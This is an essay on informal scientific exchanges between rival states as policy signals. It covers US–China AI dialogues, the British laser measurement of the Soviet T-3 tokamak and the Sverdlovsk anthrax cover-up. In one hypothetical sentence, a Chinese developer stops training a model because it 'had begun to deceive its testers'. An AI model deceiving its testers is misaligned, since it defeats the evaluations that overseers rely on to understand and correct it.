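# Informal technical exchanges between researchers in rival states as policy signals: nuclear precedents and artificial intelligence

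## What an informal technical exchange is, and how it can signal policy

An informal technical exchange is contact on technical matters between researchers or developers from different states that is not a negotiation between their governments. Examples include physicists taking their own instruments into a foreign laboratory, and programmers in two countries running the same safety test on the same AI model and comparing the results. Such contact matters most between rivals, whose governments have to guess what the other side can build and what it intends to do with it. A scientist who has seen the other side's equipment in person sometimes knows more about both than an ambassador does.

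American and Soviet scientists held such exchanges during the Cold War, and American and Chinese AI researchers have done so since 2019. In a few cases, a government learned something that it acted on for years. Other exchanges led only to a joint statement and a date for the next meeting. It isn't obvious why a government should learn anything from these exchanges, since a state with bad intentions can send friendly scientists abroad as easily as a state with good ones.

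### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks between states by who takes part. Track 1 means talks between officials. Track 2 means talks between outside experts only, such as academics, retired officials and people from think tanks or companies. In Track 1.5, officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the first two terms in 1981 in "Foreign Policy According to Freud", an article he wrote with William Davidson for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Drawing on psychology, he expected Track 2 workshops and conversations to reduce anger and fear between hostile groups, and so to help official diplomacy but not replace it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, instead defines Track 2 as a channel for ideas that governments may be unable or unwilling to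 discuss in public.

MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a Track 1.5 meeting held in Beijing in August 2026. Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, to discuss trade, political trust and cooperation on AI. A typical Track 2 dialogue took place in the same city in October 2025, when former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry spent four days discussing the digital economy off the record. It was the eighth round of a series. The participants produced a text, which the hosts published as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

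The line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is blurry in practice. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, interviewed organisers, participants and policymakers for *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. It found that people often come to Track 2 meetings with instructions from their governments and report back afterwards. It also says that Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. Since that permission is a state decision, a foreign analyst may learn something from the guest list even when there is nothing to learn from the speeches.

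A technical exchange differs from a general dialogue in what the participants do, which the tracks don't specify. The delegates to the digital economy meeting reviewed the past year's government actions and discussed semiconductors, and each could put forward whatever view suited them. A technical exchange centres on a question whose answer the other side can check, such as how hot the plasma is, how large the explosion was, or whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent. The participants usually do the work themselves, and they may produce a measurement or a method that people who weren't there can use.

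A technical exchange can take place inside or outside a Track 2 dialogue, but exchanges with more technical substance tend to have less access to officials. Founders Pledge advises against funding dialogues that have no link to policymaking, and suggests scientific conferences for anyone who only wants to solve a technical problem. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* treats distance from government as an advantage, because joint research needs no diplomatic agreement or political sponsor and its results keep their value when relations worsen. Both may be right, since a finding that no official hears of can still be good science, though it is useless as a signal.

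Some exchanges also begin as unplanned contact, meaning a meeting, request or offer that was not the stated purpose of the occasion. Organisers told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and talk more freely at the bar. However, officials sometimes ask participants to raise an idea informally, as a trial balloon, to see how the other side reacts. An offer that looks spontaneous may therefore have a ministry's backing, which makes it less candid but more informative about policy.

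### Cheap talk and costly signals

A policy signal is information about a state's intentions or capabilities that another government can use in a decision. ("State" is shorthand. What people call a state's mistrust is the sum of a great many judgments by analysts, planners and ministers, and a dialogue may reach some of them and miss the rest.)

Delegates could say most of what they tell each other just as easily if it were false, and economists call this cheap talk. Founders Pledge gives an example from a US–China nuclear dialogue that it helped to fund. According to Reuters, Chinese delegates assured the Americans that China would not resort to atomic threats over Taiwan. The assurance may be sincere, but a government that planned such threats would have good reason to give it too, and Founders Pledge warns against taking it at face value.

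*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows how much information cheap talk can convey. In its model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The sender prefers an action somewhat different from the one the receiver would choose with full knowledge. If there is no difference, the sender can credibly reveal everything. As the difference grows, the sender can credibly send only coarser messages, such as "high" or "low" instead of a number. In the paper's best-known example, once the difference reaches a quarter of the range of possibilities, the receiver can learn nothing from any message.

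So talk can be informative where the two sides' interests nearly coincide. If American biologists find a technique that would help terrorists but give armies no advantage, they have little reason to mislead their Chinese colleagues about it, and the Chinese have little reason to suspect them. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, asked former negotiators and Track 2 participants to rate twelve topics for US–China talks on AI safety, and their ratings are consistent with this. The topics rated highest on feasibility and value combined included help from AI models in making weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. Kimmel attributes this to specialists being able to discuss these threats technically and to the two governments' interests generally aligning on them.

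On most questions between rivals the interests don't align. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), traced a good deal of the danger to this: each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has an incentive to misrepresent them. One way out is a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile or false intentions would find too expensive to imitate. Let $b$ be the benefit to a state of being believed. A sincere state pays $c_s$ to send the signal, and an insincere state would have to pay $c_i$. The signal separates the two when

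$$c_s \le b < c_i$$

The sincere state is no worse off if it sends the signal, since $b - c_s$ is zero or more. The insincere state would be worse off, since $b - c_i$ is negative, so it doesn't send the signal. Anyone who sees the signal can therefore infer that the sender is sincere.

Suppose a state claims that a laboratory does only civilian work, and invites foreign specialists to visit. Suppose also that being believed is worth 10 to the state, in arbitrary units. If the claim is true, the state loses perhaps 2 from the visit, through disruption and a few revealed trade secrets. If the laboratory hides a weapons programme, the visit exposes it and the state loses 50, so only an honest state would issue the invitation.

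Expense alone doesn't show whether a state is sincere. A large delegation with business-class tickets costs a sincere state and an insincere one the same amount. Both would send it at a cost of 5 and neither would at 15, so the observer can't tell them apart in either case. The signal depends on the gap between the two states' costs. The condition also assumes that being believed is worth the same to both kinds of state, which is optimistic. A state that means to cheat may gain far more from a trusting rival, and if that gain is 60, a cost of 50 won't deter it.

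Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) later distinguished costs that a state incurs immediately, such as the expense of moving troops, from costs that it incurs only if it goes back on its word, such as a leader's humiliation at home. A visit by scientists doesn't fit easily into either category. It works as a signal because it exposes a state to scrutiny, which does little harm unless there is something to find.

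For that to work, the receiver has to be able to see what the sender has given up. The United States took a very large step when it renounced biological weapons under President Nixon. Yet Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that the Soviets saw continuing defensive work at Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory, as cover for an offensive effort, and went on believing this even though they found no evidence of one. Founders Pledge suggests that exchanges between experts might have prevented this misreading. Nobody can know, but Moscow had no good way to check the American declaration, and such exchanges could have helped with that.

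### A worked example

Signals seldom distinguish perfectly between sincere and insincere governments. Insincere governments sometimes take risks, and sincere ones sometimes refuse a visit out of habit or pride. A government that receives a signal therefore has to estimate how much more likely a sincere rival would be to send it than an insincere one. It can then use Bayes' rule to update its belief that the rival is sincere.

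Say that an analyst puts the chance that the rival is sincere at 0.3, and thinks that a sincere rival would send the signal with probability 0.9. The signal is a cheap one, a warm statement at a conference, so an insincere rival would send it with probability 0.8. After seeing it, the analyst should believe in the rival's sincerity with probability

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.27}{0.83} \approx 0.33$$

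The belief has hardly moved. Now let the signal be costly, so that an insincere rival would send it with probability only 0.1:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

A sincere rival behaves the same way in both cases. The cases differ only in what an insincere rival would have done, which is what participants in a pleasant meeting are least likely to think about.

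In principle, many warm statements could add up to the equivalent of one costly signal. Each statement multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, while the costly signal multiplies them by 9, so it would take nineteen statements to match it. The statements would also have to be independent of one another, and they are not if one ministry approves every delegation. If the rival declines to send the costly signal, the analyst's estimate of the probability that it is sincere should fall from 0.3 to about 0.05, because a sincere state would nearly always have sent it.

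These probabilities are invented, and in practice analysts would argue about every one of them. Founders Pledge makes the related point that trust determines both the starting belief and how far to revise it on new information. Trust can also fall, and a government learns something useful if a dialogue reveals that the other side is dishonest.

Founders Pledge seems right not to rest its case for these exchanges on friendship, which many organisers would see as their benefit. Those organisers cite experiments on prejudice, and a 2006 meta-analysis did find that people with more contact across groups tend to be less prejudiced, but the average correlation was modest, at −0.215. States also quarrel over real conflicts of interest, and warmer feelings among thirty delegates may never spread beyond them. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has run a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua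 University in Beijing for years, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest and explicitly not to mutual trust.

### From a meeting to a decision

A signal that scientists receive at an unofficial meeting still has to reach their government. Transfer is the passage of an idea or finding from such a meeting into a government's decisions. Founders Pledge gives a detailed account of how transfer can happen, but it has a stake in the question because it made or advised on grants for several of these dialogues, including $100,000 for the one at Brookings and $200,000 for a US–China series on nuclear risks. It describes its account as only partly validated and concedes that self-promotion makes some of the famous success stories hard to judge.

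For example, an American engineer might learn over dinner in Shanghai that a Chinese developer stopped training a model because it had begun to deceive its testers.

This news reaches the government most directly when the engineer, or more likely the organiser of the dialogue, briefs an official in Washington on what the Chinese said. Both sides expect this and don't regard it as a betrayal. One former official who takes part in talks on AI and biological weapons told the news site DefenseScoop that he and a retired general go to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". Without such colleagues, the engineer's news may never reach an official.

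Briefings can move fast when the matter is urgent. In 2020 parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent. A former policymaker who worked at the Pentagon at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised the fear in Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions, and that it then reached the Pentagon's leaders, who used the official telephone link to say that no attack was coming. This unnamed policymaker is Founders Pledge's only source for the route the warning took.

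The engineer may not have to tell anyone, because intelligence services are also interested in these dinners. An official in the same AI and biology talks said that every meeting surely included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because a report through intelligence channels would arrive sooner. Analysts can also learn from what delegates reveal unintentionally, such as who came, who deferred to whom, and whether the other delegates listened to the eminent safety researcher or ignored her. These observations are useful even if the delegates are dishonest. Afterwards, analysts can check the delegates' claims against other evidence, such as purchases of computing hardware if the claim is about a large AI project.

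Informal exchanges can convey false information as easily as true information. A delegate who exaggerates his country's capabilities can make a race worse. Some organisers therefore ask their own participants after each session what they heard and how credible it was.

An exchange can also influence policy more slowly, when a participant later joins the government. Few people understand both AI and China, so those who attend the dialogues are natural candidates for government posts. Our engineer might take one three years later and draw on what was said at the Shanghai dinner. Henry Kissinger attended several of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from the two Cold War blocs, and through them was invited to Prague. A Czech with ties to his country's intelligence service told him there in 1967 that the Soviets feared a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. Kissinger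 became National Security Advisor two years later and eventually helped bring about that rapprochement. Founders Pledge, which recounts the episode, cautions that he already knew plenty about the balance of power and that the opening might have been plain to anyone in his job.

People move between expert bodies and the state in China as well. Former leaders of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, have become government officials, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia AI is a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety and tracks the dialogues.

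Technical exchanges can help rival states agree on what their terms mean. When the engineer's hosts spoke of a "safety" problem, they could have meant either of two things, because the Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety, roughly the prevention of accidents and misuse, and AI security, the protection of AI systems from attack. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in several unofficial exchanges recalls being struck above all by how differently the two sides understand the phrase. Kimmel points out that an agreement carries little weight if the parties define its terms differently. If experts have already settled on a definition, officials can borrow it, and an analyst may later recognise it in an official text, which makes vocabulary one of the easier things to trace.

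The remaining route is publication, which needs no messenger. If the Chinese developer publishes the test results, anyone can read them, and with enough detail anyone can repeat the test. Founders Pledge expects face-to-face talk to give richer information than journals do. That is probably true for intentions, but published results have an advantage for capabilities, because retelling doesn't distort them and they reach agencies that sent nobody to the dinner. Published figures can also matter inside the country whose secrets they reveal. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts for basic figures on the balance of forces, because their own government withheld them. Developers decide how much to publish, and only five of ten leading Chinese ones reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year, according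 to Concordia figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

All five routes can fail at the last step, when the information has to reach someone with the authority to use it. According to China Focus, the American researchers who join Track 2 dialogues and the professionals who brief Congress on AI strategy work largely separately. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, on the bureaucratic obstacles to official AI safety talks, lists many American agencies, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, that each handle part of the problem, and finds that none is clearly in charge of testing models or of talking to rivals about them.

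A centralised state may be easier to influence through informal exchanges. Evangelista argued that concentrated power in the Soviet Union made foreign ideas easier to adopt once the general secretary supported them, because he could overrule the military and the arms industry. Founders Pledge thinks something similar might hold for China, but calls the comparison a major uncertainty.

### When a contact counts as having worked

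Participants are poor judges of their own success. In Kimmel's poll, people engaged in Track 2 work rated the prospects of official talks higher than former negotiators did on nearly every topic. The negotiators gave only two of the twelve topics better than even odds. Outcomes should therefore be judged by what governments did.

In every case here, a contact counts as a durable signal if a government changed a decision, an outsider can trace the change to the contact, and the decision outlasted a later political shock. The trace can be a document, a named official or a technical idea that reappears in the policy. Contact that produces meetings or statements but no traceable change in any decision is cosmetic engagement. Many contacts will fall between the two. For example, if the Pentagon witness is right, the 2020 warning changed what American leaders did that year and may have been very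 valuable, but it left no lasting policy.

The hardest part is usually tracing an informal exchange's influence on policy. The ITU claims that consensus statements from Track 2 meetings on AI have informed later official negotiations. To check this, one would need to know which negotiation was affected and which sentence in its text would have been different without those statements.

Pugwash offers a better-documented example. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to tell secret nuclear tests from earthquakes, because the Soviets would not accept foreign inspectors. Scientists at Pugwash proposed using sealed seismic detectors, called "black boxes", instead. President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. But the negotiators never used the boxes, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty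 of 1963, which still stands, avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal. There is good testimony that the contact helped unblock the talks that led to the treaty, but how much credit the scientists deserve is debatable.

The test requires a shock because many arrangements between rivals work only while relations are good. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. A decision that survives an episode like these probably rests on more than good relations. Very recent contacts have not had time to go through a shock, so it is too early to tell whether they pass. A signal that passes the test may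 still be false, because a successful deception can also steer a rival's policy for years.

That verdict will come up often with AI. The best-known American developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, several of which release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and test. A circuit of unofficial meetings has grown up around these companies. In May 2024 *The State of AI Safety in China* counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of them mainly about the safety of frontier models. The United States and China alone had more than forty unofficial dialogues of all kinds at the time. By September 2026, when the two governments were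 preparing official AI talks, Kimmel could cite a Concordia count of twelve. The participants in the eight earlier dialogues were mostly foreign policy and military experts, with few scientists and few company staff, so many of those meetings were probably general dialogues about AI rather than technical exchanges in the sense defined above.

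## Two Soviet scientific claims: one measured by visitors, one taken on trust

In 1968 physicists in Moscow claimed to have heated a gas to a temperature that no other laboratory had approached. Western experts had reason to doubt them, but the physicists let a British team measure the temperature with its own equipment, and the claim turned out to be true. Twenty years later three doctors from Moscow toured the United States to explain why dozens of people had died of anthrax in a Soviet city. Western experts had reason to doubt this account too, and nobody abroad could check the doctors' slides and statistics. Several eminent American scientists found the explanation plausible, but it turned out to be false.

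### The claim for the T-3

A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei in a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from the nuclei. Magnetic fields have to hold the plasma away from the reactor's walls. Governments at first kept this research secret. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the leading Soviet nuclear physicist, visited Britain's nuclear research centre at Harwell with Nikita Khrushchev. An international fusion community grew from that visit, according to *60 years ago* (2016) by ITER, a multinational project to build a large fusion machine in France. The secrecy ended in 1958, as ITER's *August 1968* recounts, and researchers then met every three years to compare results.

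At the 1968 meeting in Novosibirsk, physicists from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute presented results from T-3, a tokamak. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which a current running through the plasma supplies part of the magnetic field. Princeton's rival design, the stellarator, relied on external windings. The Moscow group reported a temperature of 10 million degrees and a confinement time above 10 milliseconds, about ten times better than any other fusion machine, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. Physicists usually give such temperatures in electronvolts, with 1,000 electronvolts (1 keV) equal to about 11.6 million degrees.

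The figure of 10 million degrees was for the electrons. Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Moscow group, told two American interviewers that the current heats the electrons, which then warm the heavier ions by colliding with them (Tuck and Lubkin, *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*, 1969). His group had estimated the ion temperature at 4.5 million degrees from the energy of neutral atoms that escaped from the plasma. Some physicists objected that this method gave too high a temperature, so the group also counted the neutrons from fusion reactions and got 5 million degrees. The two results agreed to within about their stated errors of 10 per cent, but the group had made both measurements on its own machine, and neither gave the electron temperature.

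An error in the electron temperature would have undermined a second claim. Experimenters compared their confinement times with the "Bohm time", a rule of thumb drawn from earlier, disappointing machines. The Bohm time falls as the electrons get hotter, so the ratio of the actual confinement time to the Bohm time is proportional to the electron temperature. The Moscow group reported a ratio of 30 in Novosibirsk and 100 by the following spring. Physicists generally thought a reactor would need a ratio between 100 and 1,000. If the electrons had been at a tenth of the reported temperature, the ratio reported as 30 would have been only 3.

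### Taking a temperature with a laser

Culham, the British fusion laboratory, had spent about five years developing a method that measures the electrons directly. *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density* (Hughes, 1962) had proposed it soon after the invention of the laser. An experimenter fires a laser pulse through the plasma, and the free electrons scatter a little of the light sideways, a process called Thomson scattering. The laser light has a single wavelength. An electron moving towards the detector shortens the wavelength of the light it scatters, and one moving away lengthens it, for the same reason that a passing siren changes pitch. The faster the electrons move, the more the scattered wavelengths spread out.

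If the electrons share one temperature $T_e$, the intensity $I$ of the scattered light at a wavelength shift $\Delta\lambda$ follows a bell curve:

$$I \propto e^{-(\Delta\lambda/w)^2}, \qquad w = 2\lambda_0 \sin\!\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2k_B T_e}{m_e c^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the laser's wavelength, $\theta$ the angle between the beam and the line to the detector, $k_B$ Boltzmann's constant, $m_e$ the electron's mass and $c$ the speed of light. The width $w$ grows with the square root of the temperature. With a ruby laser, which has a wavelength of 694 nanometres, and a detector at right angles to the beam, the width is about 61 nanometres at 1 keV and about 19 nanometres at 0.1 keV, so the two temperatures are easy to tell apart.

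Experimenters usually plot the logarithm of the intensity against the square of the shift, which turns the bell curve into a straight line, and get the temperature from the slope. Lazarus (1983), in *A comment on the calculation of Te from Thomson scattering data*, later pointed out that fitting a line in this way introduces an error. But the plot also shows whether the electrons have a single temperature, because the points would not lie on one line if a few very fast electrons carried most of the energy.

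The measurement is difficult because the electrons scatter so little light. At the density Tuck and Lubkin give for T-3, a centimetre of plasma scatters roughly three parts in a hundred billion of the beam. That light scatters in all directions, so the detector receives only a small share of it and has to distinguish that share from the plasma's own glow.

### What the British team found

Artsimovich invited Bas Pease, Culham's director, to send a British team to Moscow to check his figures. Like the laboratory visit in the first section, the invitation was a costly signal, because foreign specialists would have publicly exposed an invented temperature. It was therefore good evidence that Artsimovich believed his figures, but only a measurement could show whether they were right, since an honest physicist can misread his instruments.

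By December 1968 Culham had picked the spectroscopist Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock, the laser specialist Mike Forrest and a 27-year-old theoretician, Derek Robinson, for its team. Harry Jones went as technician. They set up at the Kurchatov Institute in the spring with five tonnes of equipment. They had to open up the ring to fit windows, install stable optical benches, and steer the laser beam through the machine. ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War* uses Forrest's memoir to describe the trouble they had in the basement, where the laser was to stand. The sand under the concrete had sunk, so the floor shook whenever the flywheel generators ran, and the hosts grew impatient.

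The team got its first clear result on 22 July 1969, when Robinson recorded an electron temperature of 1 keV in his notebook and a Polaroid photograph showed the scattered light unambiguously. By early August the team had fired its laser into some 88 plasma shots, and most of the temperatures were around 10 million degrees. *Nature* held back its centenary issue to include the results. A Soviet physicist who had gone to Culham in exchange for the team later told an ITER seminar that he remembered the British figure as almost twice as good as the one announced in Novosibirsk. He may have been comparing it with the lower Soviet figure for the ions.

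### How the result changed American fusion research

Artsimovich spent a month that year lecturing and visiting laboratories in the United States, and his visit prompted tokamak proposals from Princeton, Oak Ridge, MIT and others. Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (1969) reported this on 1 July, three weeks before the breakthrough in Moscow. ITER's account says Princeton decided instantly to convert its Model C stellarator into a tokamak, but these dates suggest the decision took slightly longer. The British measurement probably did more than the lectures to get the American plans built, because it answered the objection that the Soviet temperatures were wrong.

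Artsimovich had advised the Americans to wait a year or two, until his group was sure of its interpretation. He may have been acting out of scientific caution, but the delay would also have preserved the Soviet lead, and he told Lubkin that laboratories should specialise, his own in tokamaks. The Americans did not need to work out his motive once they had a measurement they trusted.

*Princeton's Symmetrical Tokamak from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months* (Bushnell, Grove and Joyce, 1971) describes how engineers rebuilt the racetrack-shaped stellarator as a circle and added new field coils. The converted machine soon matched the T-3 results, and laboratories in France, Japan and Germany also turned to tokamaks. In a talk reported by Caltech, Roy Gould, who directed fusion research at the US Atomic Energy Commission, credited the renewed optimism about fusion to the Soviet machine and the American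 results that followed it.

This is a durable signal by the definition used here, because outsiders can trace the decision to convert the stellarator back to the contact with Moscow, and the commitment outlasted the collapse of East–West relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. By then American tokamaks held the records. Murakami and Eubank's 1979 review in *Physics Today* listed a Princeton machine with ions at 6.5 keV. When fusion budgets fell in the 1980s, American managers protected tokamaks by cutting the alternatives. It helped that the Americans no longer depended on Soviet goodwill. Princeton had reproduced the result, so American research could continue even if a quarrel with Moscow ended the visits.

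### The tainted-meat explanation

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, is a large industrial city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. In April and May 1979 people there died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. Early in 1980 an émigré magazine blamed an explosion at a military laboratory. If the laboratory had been developing weapons, it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which both superpowers had joined. In March the American embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. The Soviet foreign ministry replied within days that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. Washington rejected this explanation and accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, but kept most of its evidence secret.

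Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, advised the US government's working group on the outbreak that year. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls thinking the Soviet explanation "at least plausible". One reason was the timing, since bad meat can sit in a refrigerator and infect people for weeks, while an airborne cloud soon passes. He concluded that the only way to find out was to go there.

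Soviet officials turned down his requests until 1986, when he tried again through the Pugwash organisation. He had asked to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk, but the officials instead invited him to Moscow to talk with four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. He briefed the American embassy on the third day of the talks. On a later visit, he told American diplomats that the Soviet explanation was plausible but that its truthfulness was a separate question.

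In April 1988 Pyotr Burgasov, who had been deputy health minister during the outbreak, came to the United States with two other doctors. They spoke in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to more than 200 medical scientists and arms control specialists, some of them from the government. Meselson set out their account that September in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists. The doctors said that a plant near the city had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal, a feed supplement. Livestock that ate it fell ill, and their owners sold the meat privately. By the doctors' count, 96 people had anthrax, 79 in the intestinal form and 17 in the skin form, and 64 died. One of the doctors showed colour photographs of damaged intestines from the autopsies. They said they had seen no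 sign that anyone had inhaled anthrax, and no cases among military personnel. When asked what the military laboratory in the city was for, Burgasov referred the questioner to the defence ministry.

Meselson judged the account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. He thought the American version needed a careful review, and that further Soviet documents might remove any reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. The Reagan administration disagreed. In December 1987, after Meselson's Moscow talks but before the tour, it had told Congress that the meat explanation did not fit the information it held. No one has documented any effect of the tour on American policy. By the standard used here, the tour was cosmetic engagement. That was fortunate, because a government that believed the doctors would have withdrawn a charge that was largely right.

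### Yeltsin's admission and the map of the victims

In 1990 the Russian press began carrying interviews with Sverdlovsk physicians who questioned the official story about the meat. One local health official, who had spent months seizing and testing meat, remembered that he and his colleagues had all understood the story to be "utter nonsense", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. In May 1992 a Moscow newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin was in a position to know because he had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979.

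Yeltsin gave no details, however, and the head of the disarmament committee he had set up soon expressed doubt that the military laboratory was the source. Outsiders still had only the conflicting statements of two Russian officials to go on. An admission is usually more believable than a denial because it is more damaging to the speaker. But Yeltsin was a new president speaking about a fallen regime's secret police, so his admission harmed him less than it would have harmed a Soviet leader.

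Meselson left for Russia only days after the quotation appeared, as Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, tells it. His group worked in Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993, and Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published the findings in *Science*. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The group pieced the outbreak together from what was left:

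- a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had used to compensate families
- the graves in the part of a city cemetery set aside for the victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
- hospital lists of patients screened for anthrax
- interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead, which the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed

The researchers used the interviews to find out where each person had been in the daytime during the first week of April 1979. They could place 66 patients on a map. Of these, 57 had been in a strip about 4 kilometres long that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in it. Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. Those classes began on Monday 2 April and the first patient on record fell ill on 4 April, so there were only a few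 days when the reservists could have caught the disease.

The group obtained wind observations from Sverdlovsk's airport from an archive in Boulder, Colorado. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the line of the strip only on 2 April. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the reports recorded wind from that direction. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the wind had carried anthrax from the laboratory on 2 April. Some victims had fallen ill and died up to six weeks after exposure, but their paper explained such delays by citing experiments on monkeys from the 1950s and 1960s. The late cases were therefore already a weak reason in 1988 to prefer the meat explanation.

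Meselson called the result "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. It is very strong evidence of where the disease came from, because cases caused by contaminated meat would not be expected to follow the wind. It could not show what the laboratory had been working on or why the release happened, questions the researchers left open. Some Russian officials still hold to the meat story, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, and Burgasov later suggested that the strains came from Canada or South Africa.

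### What the visitors could check

The British physicists had built the laser, and they aimed it and read the results themselves, so on any working day they could have embarrassed their hosts by getting a result that contradicted the Soviet claim. The hosts controlled the machine and could in principle have interfered with it, but it is hard to see how they could have faked the light that a hot plasma scatters into the visitors' detector.

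The Americans who heard the doctors in 1988 could do little more than ask questions. They had no records, tissue samples or survivors of their own to examine, and they saw only the autopsy photographs that the speakers had chosen to show. Most of them would have known that inhaled anthrax and the kind caught from food are difficult or impossible to tell apart by symptoms alone, because, as Meselson's article explains, the same toxin spreads through the whole body. Honest and dishonest delegations would both have described fever, vomiting and sudden death. In the terms of the worked example in the first section, the probability of hearing this account was nearly the same whether or not the delegation was honest, so the lectures should have barely changed a careful listener's view.

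Most of what the doctors said was true. They had reported 64 deaths, and the later study counted 66. Animals had died south of the city, and there was a cluster of cases at a ceramics factory. The doctors attributed that cluster to infected carcasses on sale there, but the map indicates that the wind carried the disease to the factory. Anyone who checked the true details would have found them sound and might have trusted the doctors more. Their account was false mainly about how people had caught the disease, and the best evidence on that was in Sverdlovsk. In 1993, the Russian pathologists who had done the autopsies published their findings and reported that the victims had inhaled it.

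A visiting scientist could be in the country without having access to the evidence. Donald Ellis, an American exchange scientist, worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979, while people were dying there, and told journalists that he learned of the outbreak only after he got home.

In fairness, the American scientists who later joined the field study remembered wanting more evidence in 1988, and Meselson had been asking to visit the city for years. Because of Washington's secrecy, the scientists also had to weigh a detailed Soviet account against an American charge they couldn't examine. Parts of the American version were wrong, too. According to that version, military doctors took over the hospital from civilians, but the field study found that the military had played little or no part in the medical response. Still, "plausible" was a poor guide to whether the Soviet account was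 true, because a health ministry with nine years to prepare could be expected to tell a story without visible contradictions. Similar caution applies when an AI developer publishes tests of its own model that nobody else can run.

The exchanges, including the 1988 tour, gave Meselson contacts that he could use once the Soviet Union had collapsed. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the physicians he had met in Moscow in 1986, became a co-author of the 1994 study, and Burgasov supplied documents on the livestock deaths. But the invitation to Sverdlovsk came from a local university, with letters of introduction from an adviser to Yeltsin, and it is doubtful that any amount of collegial discussion would have persuaded the Soviet government to issue one.

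### Whether fusion was simply the easy case

The obvious objection to this comparison is that the physicists had no secret to protect, since fusion had been open science for a decade. Physics Today's *US-Soviet atomic-energy cooperation continues* (1973) traces official agreements on peaceful atomic research between the two countries back to 1959. Artsimovich also had good reason to admit visitors, because outside confirmation of his discovery would make his laboratory famous. A host hiding an illegal weapons laboratory would keep them out.

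The objection is partly right, but it exaggerates how harmless the visit was. The Kurchatov Institute had begun as "Laboratory Number Two", the home of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. Forrest noticed equipment there so much finer than the rest that the team took it to be military. The KGB bugged the visitors' flats. When Robinson and his wife remarked over breakfast that a kitchen bulb had burnt out, someone replaced it while she was out shopping. UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow* notes that the British team needed top-level clearance for the trip. Both states saw risks in the visit and found ways to manage them. The Soviet hosts could do so because the secrets were in other buildings and the measurement required access only to the T-3.

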